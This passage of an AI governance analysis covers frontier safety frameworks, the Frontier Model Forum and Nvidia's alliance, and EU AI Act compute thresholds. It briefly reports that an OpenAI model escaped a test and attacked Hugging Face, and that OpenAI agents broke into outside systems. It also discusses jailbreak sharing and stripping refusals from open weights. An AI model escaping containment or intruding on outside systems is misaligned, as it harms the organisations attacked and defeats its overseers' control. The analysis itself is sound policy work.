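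Openness is a weaker predictor of which signatories published frameworks. Meta and NVIDIA release weights and published frameworks, while Inflection keeps its models closed and did not. Five of the six signatories without frameworks release weights, but so do six of the eight smaller signatories, so a high number was likely anyway. There are too few companies to separate the effects of size and openness properly. If openness were the main obstacle, though, Meta should have found publishing a framework as hard as Mistral did.

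A published document may also leave out what the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared all 12 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three. Cohere's had none of them. It concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, which are real problems but mostly not the severe risks the signatories had in mind.

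Stricter reviewers found even less compliance. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies just after the deadline and reported that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave low marks throughout. These studies assess documents, which are much easier to inspect than conduct. A company could test carefully but describe its testing badly, or the reverse.

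### Meta, Mistral and Zhipu

Meta is the best example of an open-weight developer that did what it had promised. It published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) starts from outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill or an automated break-in to a well-defended company network. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios, the essential stages on the way to it, and asks how much a model would help someone carry them out.

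Based on the answer, Meta assigns the model one of three risk levels. A model that gives no significant help is moderate risk, and Meta may release it. A model that gives significant help without enabling a whole scenario is high risk, and Meta will not release it until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the risk is critical, and Meta stops development. These rules work for open weights because they require Meta to decide before release.

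The word "uniquely" means that Meta counts a model as critical only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Meta also excludes any outcome that people can already achieve with existing tools. This is a strict version of marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what is available anyway. It keeps Meta from classifying a model as critical for giving information that a search engine already provides. But if a rival publishes a model that could cause a catastrophe, an equally capable model from Meta may no longer count as critical, and each developer could cite the previous release to justify its own.

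Outsiders would also struggle to check Meta's decisions about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess this, but Meta wrote that the science of testing was too weak to support definite numbers, and left the decision to its own experts and senior managers. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the cyber thresholds were very high, that Meta did not always describe its safeguards, and that those it did describe were unpromising. Some of the safeguards, including misuse filters and blocking by location, would not work once people had the weights. Meta candidly listed better ways to monitor open models after release as a subject for future research, which shows that it had no satisfactory method at the time.

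In April 2026 Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model, with a private preview for selected partners (Fortune, 2026). On the same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a revised framework, which added loss of control to the dangers Meta tests for and applied the same standards to open and closed releases. Meta also promised a safety report with each frontier model.

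The first of those reports, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), concluded that layered safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. Meta was also monitoring live traffic for problems that its tests had missed. Neither the conclusion nor the monitoring covers copies of a model that people download and run themselves. By August, Meta was planning to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, according to Fortune (2026). To keep the Seoul promise, it would have to make a new safety case that didn't rely on safeguards tied to its servers, even if the model itself had hardly changed.

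Mistral signed on the same day as Meta and had published no framework two years later. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies, with a score of 0.33 on a scale where 4.0 is an A. The score may be somewhat harsh, because Mistral did not answer the institute's survey and was graded on what it had made public. The reviewers complained that its leaders downplay frontier risk and at times dismiss it. Mistral does some safety work, such as Shieldstral, a filter for harmful content, but a filter does not replace a statement of which capabilities would lead the company to withhold a model.

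Zhipu is more forthcoming than Mistral, but it has still not published its own thresholds or said what it would do if a model crossed one. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke in Seoul of a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". The company answered the 2026 survey, and the reviewers credited it with useful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from its models inside the company. Its staff also helped write the framework that Tse and colleagues proposed.

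The pledge looks weaker when signatories are compared with companies that never signed. On safety frameworks, the institute's reviewers gave Zhipu a D-, the same grade as Alibaba, and Mistral an F, the same as DeepSeek. These grades show no sign that signing changed what Zhipu or Mistral did. However, two pairs of companies are too few to prove much, and the reviewers said the Chinese grades largely reflected China's regulations.

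### Why six companies published nothing

The work of writing a framework is a poor explanation for not publishing one. METR offers free examples, including one for developers still behind the frontier, and its sample framework is available in English, French and Chinese. Magic, a small company, committed to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying a frontier coding model. A company with no frontier model could make the same kind of conditional commitment in a few pages.

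Carrying out a serious framework is far more expensive than writing one. A developer may need biologists, security specialists and uplift studies, which compare people attempting a task with the model to people using ordinary resources such as textbooks and the internet. Amazon can spread that cost over a huge business, but at 01.AI or Mistral it competes with the next model for funding. A careful company might reasonably hesitate to publish promises it could not afford to keep, but it should have considered the cost before signing.

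On 21 and 22 November 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held an invitation-only conference in the San Francisco Bay Area for about 100 people from signatory companies and research organisations. The AI Security Institute's call for papers, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), invited companies to present drafts for comment and asked what resources would help those that did not yet have a framework or a frontier model. The conference was a sensible follow-up to the pledge and gave smaller signatories a chance to learn directly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

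However, none of the listed topics dealt specifically with open-weight release. The cybersecurity topic covered how to keep weights from getting out, which is of limited use to a company that intends to publish them. Participants in the Columbia Convening had met in San Francisco two days earlier to discuss the safety of open models. A year after the second conference, the six companies still had no framework.

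Lack of staff probably best explains Inflection's failure to publish a safety framework. Co-founder Reid Hoffman said in Seoul that the company looked forward to discussing its framework at the French summit, but by then most of the people who might have written one worked at Microsoft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites an Inflection document called "Our policy on frontier safety", but METR does not count it as a framework. Staffing is a weaker explanation for Zhipu, whose employees helped write a framework for others.

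*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. A different explanation may matter more for these companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) observed that self-governance and public disclosure are less common in Chinese companies, and that existing regulation leaves less need for them. This would explain the missing frameworks but not excuse them, because the companies had promised foreign governments a public document. It also cannot explain the cases of Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute, which are not Chinese.

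The commitments include no penalty for any company that misses the deadline, assign nobody to check compliance, and do not provide for removing a company from the list. METR and the Midas Project chose to check compliance themselves. A company that broke its commitments risked some bad publicity, which matters more to Google or Meta than to a developer whose customers have never heard of the pledge. Large companies also had lawyers and policy staff whose job was to maintain good relations with governments. These differences may be most of the reason size predicts publication so well.

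The large laboratories have since used the same freedom. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. The Seoul commitments allowed signatories to change their approach if they explained their reasons publicly. It is at least doubtful that this allows a company to drop the central promise, which is to stop if it cannot control the risk. If Anthropic will pause only when its rivals do, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which promised nothing in Seoul, can affect whether Anthropic keeps its promise.

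## The Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Governments drew up the Seoul commitments, but developers have also set up their own bodies. The Frontier Model Forum's six members, all large American companies, exchange confidential findings about the dangers of their models. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker Nvidia launched in July 2026, has more than 120 members and publishes security tools for anyone to use. Only Microsoft and Amazon belong to both.

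### Admission to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and will help with the Forum's work. It defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that definition excludes every model already on the market. The news site Futurism noted that Meta was missing and called the body mostly symbolic because no government could enforce its rules.

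Meta and Amazon joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul pledge, and no company has joined since. The Forum required both to show that they were deploying frontier models or building toward them, and that they had a record of building safety measures into development. Meta was releasing its Llama models openly at the time, so publishing weights did not disqualify a company.

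The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the current criteria, which are more detailed. A member must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It also needs a review process that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and must support outside research and third-party evaluations. It must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

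The Frontier Model Forum has loosened its definition of a frontier model to include more companies that could contribute. Under its *Our mission*, a general-purpose model now qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

The published criteria describe no vote on applications and no right of appeal. Applicants write to the Forum, whose executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to an operating board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one representative from each of the six companies on that board, so an applicant needs the goodwill of its competitors. Most of the six representatives listed work in policy or public affairs.

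### What the members share

The main benefit of membership is confidential information about how models fail. At first the Forum did this informally. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies knew about them. In March 2025, after about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, all six members signed a formal agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that they can exchange:

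- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as skill with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, or the ability to act without human control

Members have since exchanged safety procedures, collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. They also used the exchange to write guidance on prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The update gives no figures and no example of an attack that the exchange prevented, so outsiders cannot judge how much the exchange has helped.

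This kind of exchange works better with a small membership. A collection of working jailbreaks can be used for attacks, and each additional company that holds it is another place it can leak from. Companies are probably also more candid about their failures when the others have comparable failures to share in return, but a developer with one modest model would receive far more than it gave.

Foreign members, such as a French or Canadian developer, would add legal work because export controls would matter more. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law.

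Some of the information also concerns other developers. According to the commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese distillation of their models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and all three companies consider it an attack when done at scale without permission. They could hardly share their detection methods with a company they suspected of doing this.

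Non-members can read what the Forum publishes. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 short briefs and five technical reports. None of their titles mentions open-weight release, although five of the six members have released the weights of some models. The Forum also manages a fund for outside research, which has paid for work such as a test of whether models can help people with practical virology. The test's 322 questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academics.

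In November 2026 the Forum asked for public comment on a method of rating jailbreaks by how much dangerous cyber capability they unlock and how easily people can find and use them (*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) likened it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. The method would help a company that hosts an open-weight model behind filters. It would be less useful to the model's developer for judging the risk from downloaded copies, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away without needing a jailbreak.

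### Which other developers would qualify

The 12-month test is fairly easy for the best open-weight developers to pass. If the leading open-weight model is 93 days behind the frontier, as Raschka estimated, it should comfortably outperform models that have been in use for a year. Moonshot AI would very likely pass, given how its Kimi model scored against Amazon's and Meta's. Ai2 would fail because its models are well below the frontier.

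More open-weight developers would fail to meet the safety requirements. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published safety framework in June 2026. Mistral's leaders have at times dismissed frontier risk, and they would also have to acknowledge it publicly.

Cohere is harder to classify. It has published a framework, but the framework has no capability thresholds. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026) reported that Cohere had released the weights of Command A+, its most powerful language model so far. It is doubtful whether that model beats everything OpenAI or Google had in wide use a year earlier.

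Nvidia probably has the best case for joining of any outsider, because it has ample money, its own open models and a published framework. SpaceXAI, which signed in Seoul as xAI, has a framework and strong models, but would find its safety record harder to defend. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had cheaply broken the safeguards of SpaceXAI's Grok, while those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held. But it broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini just as cheaply, and Google is a founding member of the Forum. The published criteria include no procedure for reviewing existing members.

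The cost of membership is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Forum runs on member fees and had operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Split equally, that would be $500,000 per company, which is noticeable for a non-profit such as Ai2 but small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Running a credible safety review takes more money than membership does, and more specialised staff.

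There seems to be no public report of any smaller or open-weight developer applying to join the Forum, apart from Meta and Amazon, which release some of their weights. There is also no report of the Forum turning one away. Applications go to an email address, so the Forum could have refused one without it becoming public. A company like Mistral may also see little point in paying to join a body that its larger rivals run.

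### Nvidia's alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, three days after signing an open letter supporting open weights. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* reported 37 founding members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palantir, SAP, Siemens and Hugging Face. Most sold cloud services, security products or business software, though a few, such as IBM, Naver and Thinking Machines Lab, trained their own models. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects, was also a founding member and now hosts the Alliance.

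The members want to build and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents, and to influence policy. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and warns that blanket restrictions would leave defenders dependent on a few closed providers. Its main example is a break-in at Hugging Face that month, when closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code and the company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

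Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but replies that closed models carry risks too. This is true, but it leaves out the control that the developer of a closed model keeps after release.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Z.ai were absent at the Alliance's launch. Amazon joined on 4 August, and SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported the Alliance's growth the same day. By late October the members also included Mistral, Cohere, Reflection AI, EleutherAI and SpaceXAI. Half of the 20 Seoul signatories were members by then, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Z.ai were still absent.

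SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had helped to start the Coalition for Secure AI with Nvidia and Cohere, so the large laboratories don't object to broad security groups on principle. Opposition to open weights doesn't fully explain their absence either, because OpenAI and Google eventually signed the July letter. OpenAI had a particular reason to stay away, since the attacker in Nvidia's main example was an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test.

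The Next Web wrote, without citing a source, that the Alliance had not invited Z.ai. It is not publicly known whether Z.ai tried to join. American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models at the time, so a Chinese laboratory would have been an awkward founding member for a group that hoped to persuade those officials. The later list includes Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, but no Chinese laboratory.

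### The Alliance's tools and the SAFE proposal

Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes the many software tools that Alliance members had put forward by August. Nvidia offered NOOA, a framework that makes AI agents' behaviour easier to test and trace, and Garak, which checks language models for data leaks and jailbreaks before release. Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Uber published parts of a system that reconstructs an agent's actions from prompt to result and handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day inside the company. Mistral added its Shieldstral filter.

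The Alliance deserves only some of the credit. Garak, Cedar and Microsoft's testing kit PyRIT were available well before it existed, and members might have released the newer tools anyway. Nearly all of this work concerns the security of software and agents, and none of it establishes when a model is too dangerous to release.

The most relevant proposal for frontier safety is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which the Linux Foundation published for comment on 4 August. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat were among the companies that worked on it. Under SAFE, organisations would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI agents. The exchange would warn those affected, look for safeguards that repeatedly failed in the same way, and publish recommendations. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE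 as a request for comments, whereas the Forum's exchange has been running since March 2025.

### How the two bodies compare

| | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Nvidia and 36 others |
| Members | 6 | More than 120 |
| Admission | Tests of capability, safety record and commitment | Open to industry, researchers and governments |
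| Main aim | Reduce severe risks from frontier models | Build open security tools and defend open models |
| Confidential exchange | In use among members | Proposed |

The Alliance requires no safety record, so membership is weak evidence that a model developer is careful. A company can join without having tested a model for dangerous capabilities or even trained one. DoorDash, Pinterest and Visa are all members. This makes sense for a group that shares defensive software, since a food-delivery company running AI agents needs to secure them too.

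Both bodies' policies suit their founders' businesses. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when many companies train and run models instead of renting them from a few. Google and Amazon, which could be among those few, also design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Four months before launching the Alliance, NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition of eight AI companies to develop an open model on Nvidia's cloud service. Five of the eight later appeared on the Alliance's list.

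The Forum's founders all sell access to closed models, and open-weight models are often cheaper. Meserole told Congress that when a developer releases a distilled model openly, criminals get its capabilities without safeguards that might stop them. That is a real danger, but action against distillation would also protect his members' revenue. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole said he would not advocate specific measures. Either side may still be right about security, but their commercial interests are a reason to give more weight to test results and working tools than to their policy statements.

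### Who should receive threat information

Companies outside the Forum face many of the same attackers as its members. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents throughout their cyberattacks, and that less skilled criminals were selling ransomware written with AI. These attackers can switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Someone who finds a jailbreak for Claude may well try it on a hosted copy of Kimi, and the host could update its filters if it were warned.

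Who should receive a warning depends on what it contains. A list of an attacker's accounts or internet addresses is useful to almost any company and helps a new attacker very little. A working jailbreak is useful to a developer or host that can block it, but dangerous to share with most others. A method that makes models better at designing pathogens should probably be shared only with the few people who can test for it and reduce the risk. The Forum already makes similar distinctions in biology, where a March 2025 brief sorted safety-test information into what to publish, what to give only to trusted experts and what to keep private.

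In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing its information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. Three months later the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote that experts from fields such as cybersecurity can supply insights that individual AI companies lack. Yet when Meserole described the agreement to Congress in June, he mentioned only the six members as parties.

He also urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because trust takes time to build. That is a reasonable point, although he runs one of those channels. However, a members-only channel does little to help a company like Hugging Face, which was outside the Forum when a member's model attacked it. SAFE would be better suited to warning such a company. But almost any organisation can join the Alliance, so SAFE would be a poor place to share working jailbreaks if all members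 could see them.

There is a strong case for keeping jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities secret, but it does not extend to attackers' addresses or warnings to victims. Forum membership is a crude way to decide who should receive even the most sensitive findings. Nvidia could probably protect a secret as well as Meta can, and a company that hosts open-weight models may be the only one able to block a jailbreak on its service. The Forum could check a recipient's security and its ability to act without also asking for three years of funding.

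## The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. By contrast, a company can decline to sign the Seoul commitments, and the Frontier Model Forum can turn an applicant away. Under the Act, developers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, must evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. Meta refused to sign it and no Chinese developer is listed as a signatory, but the duties still apply to them.

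### How the Act selects models

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, sorts models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. They exclude a model that can only transcribe speech or play chess, however much computation was used to train it.

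The Commission concedes that computation is an "imperfect proxy" for capability. It uses the measure because nobody could write a workable list of the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do, and because developers can estimate a single number fairly easily. It changed the figure after a public consultation. Its examples below 10²³ came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think typical of the developers the Act should cover.

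The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the same notice that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category.

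The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This would let it deal with a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) start with the number of weights, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation or its estimated cost. The Commission can change the threshold itself as training becomes more efficient, but the text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

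### What open-source models are excused from

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives every developer of a general-purpose model four main duties. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are excused from the first two duties.

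To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must also not make money from the model. Many open-weight models would probably fail these tests. For example, Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open limits commercial use.

The Act's open-source exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk. Open-weight developers of these models have the same duties as OpenAI, and no developer has systemic-risk duties for other models. The exemption therefore saves open-source developers some paperwork but does not excuse them from any safety testing. Which models count as carrying systemic risk matters much more for safety than the exemption does.

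### Estimating which side a model is on

A common estimate of training computation is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active weights, and D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, then about four more per weight to work out how to adjust the weights.

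PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula reproduces the Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10²².

N counts only active weights because many recent models use a fraction of their weights for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

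C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

| Model | Released | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Multiple of the 10²⁵ line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.33 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.68 |

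Llama took more than eleven times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek reported better scores for its own model on most tests. GLM-5 is much newer than either but falls below the compute threshold. For these three models, the threshold reflects how efficiently a company trained its model more than how capable the model is.

The formula leaves out some of the computation that the law counts. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, can also take a lot of computation. DeepSeek-V3 would cross the threshold only if this extra computation were twice as large as that of its original training. For GLM-5, a little under half would be enough, so the estimate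 does not show whether Z.ai has a systemic-risk model.

A developer can instead count the hours its chips ran and multiply them by the chips' speed. The Commission used this method for a model with one billion weights, trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and got 6.5 × 10²³. Outsiders rarely have the records to repeat the calculation.

The Commission applies a separate test to people who modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that they normally take on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does this and publishes the result would not normally count as a new developer.

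### How small developers took part in the drafting

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began work on the code on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first online meeting, including developers, industry representatives, academics and civil-society groups, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text. Over 1,000 participants eventually contributed, including small and medium-sized companies, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

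The experts went through three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, about two months after the May target (Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*). Hearing from so many people was worth that short delay. The process stayed manageable because participants could comment without having to agree, whereas the governments at Bletchley and Paris had to accept a common text.

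The code helps small developers mainly by applying its safety and security chapter only to developers of models with systemic risk, so most small companies can ignore that chapter. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, and the transparency chapter includes a standard form for the documentation. Recital 109 of the Act also calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, without excessive cost. However, a company with fifty employees that trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold would still have to evaluate it and reduce its risks.

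The code also makes some allowance for open weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model. This is more realistic than the Seoul promise to keep risks below a threshold after release.

### Who signed

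About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, Euronews reported (Kroet, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) now lists 21 full signatories.

| Type | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratories | 5 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other established companies | 3 | Fastweb, IBM, ServiceNow |
| Smaller developers of language models | 8 | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Cohere, Domyn, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Pleias, WRITER |
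| Smaller developers of image models | 2 | Black Forest Labs, Bria AI |
| Other small AI companies | 3 | AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo |

Thirteen of the 21 signatories are small companies, a larger share than in Seoul. Few of them are likely to have trained a model using anywhere near 10²⁵ operations, so for most, signing concerns documentation and copyright. Publishing weights evidently did not prevent companies from signing, since Anthropic is the only one of the five large laboratories that has kept all its models closed.

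The Commission promises companies that sign the code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Signatories also discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. According to its text, the code creates no new obligations, but Meta had some reason to worry, since a regulator could come to treat detailed guidance as the normal standard. Meta's objection was not to open-weight rules in particular; Mistral, which also publishes weights, signed the code.

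xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It complained that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. For frontier safety this is a better outcome than a full signature from a company with no frontier model.

Mistral's signature on the code may be more useful than its Seoul pledge, after which it published no safety framework. Signatories that develop systemic-risk models commit to write such a framework and give it to the AI Office, but they do not always have to publish it, so Mistral could have met this commitment out of public view. A regulator can now ask to see the document, which was not the case under the Seoul pledge.

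The absence of Chinese developers is harder to interpret. They also did not sign a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. According to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, signing could help them sell in Europe, where Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its software, but might also attract Chinese restrictions on sending advanced model weights abroad. The article adds that staying out leaves them with higher compliance costs and less influence over the rules.

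Huxiu also writes that any frontier Chinese model with at least 70 billion weights must meet the full systemic-risk duties, but Article 51 sets no such threshold. If the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is about right, DeepSeek has no systemic-risk duties for that model unless the Commission designates it. If such a model is also open-source, its developer loses rather little by not signing the code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

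The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

During the first year, the AI Office relied on discussions with companies. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, even the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This is one official's impression, but it goes against the usual assumption that small companies struggle more with regulation.

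The Commission can now demand information, test a model, order its developer to reduce the model's risks, and restrict or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The Commission may fine much less, but the maximum is 30% of annual turnover for a developer with a turnover of €50 million, compared with 3% for Google.

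The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not name the recipients. She said that some of the most advanced developers had received questions about safety and security, and that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

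Some of the safety questions fit closed models better. Virkkunen asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. Neither question is very relevant once a model's weights are public. She also asked about outside testing before release, and an open-weight developer's answers on that would be much more informative.

In September a spokesman for the European Commission said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. OpenAI could obey such an order for a closed model, but Meta could not fully obey one for Muse Spark Open.

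By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fine seems to have been publicly reported so far. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the size of the unit that evaluates models. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

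With so few staff, the AI Office will naturally look first at the best-known companies. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 against a two-tier system, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open-weight models get little. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients of the August requests, and all three sell closed frontier models. But this is not yet evidence of such a system, because the Commission has not published the full list and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may explain why those two received requests.

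The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission, one aim was to give the AI Office central oversight of systems built on general-purpose models. The amendment did not change the threshold or the open-source exemption.

### California's revenue line, and what thresholds miss

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, bases developers' obligations on both training computation and revenue. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Anyone who develops such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law does not exempt open-weight models.

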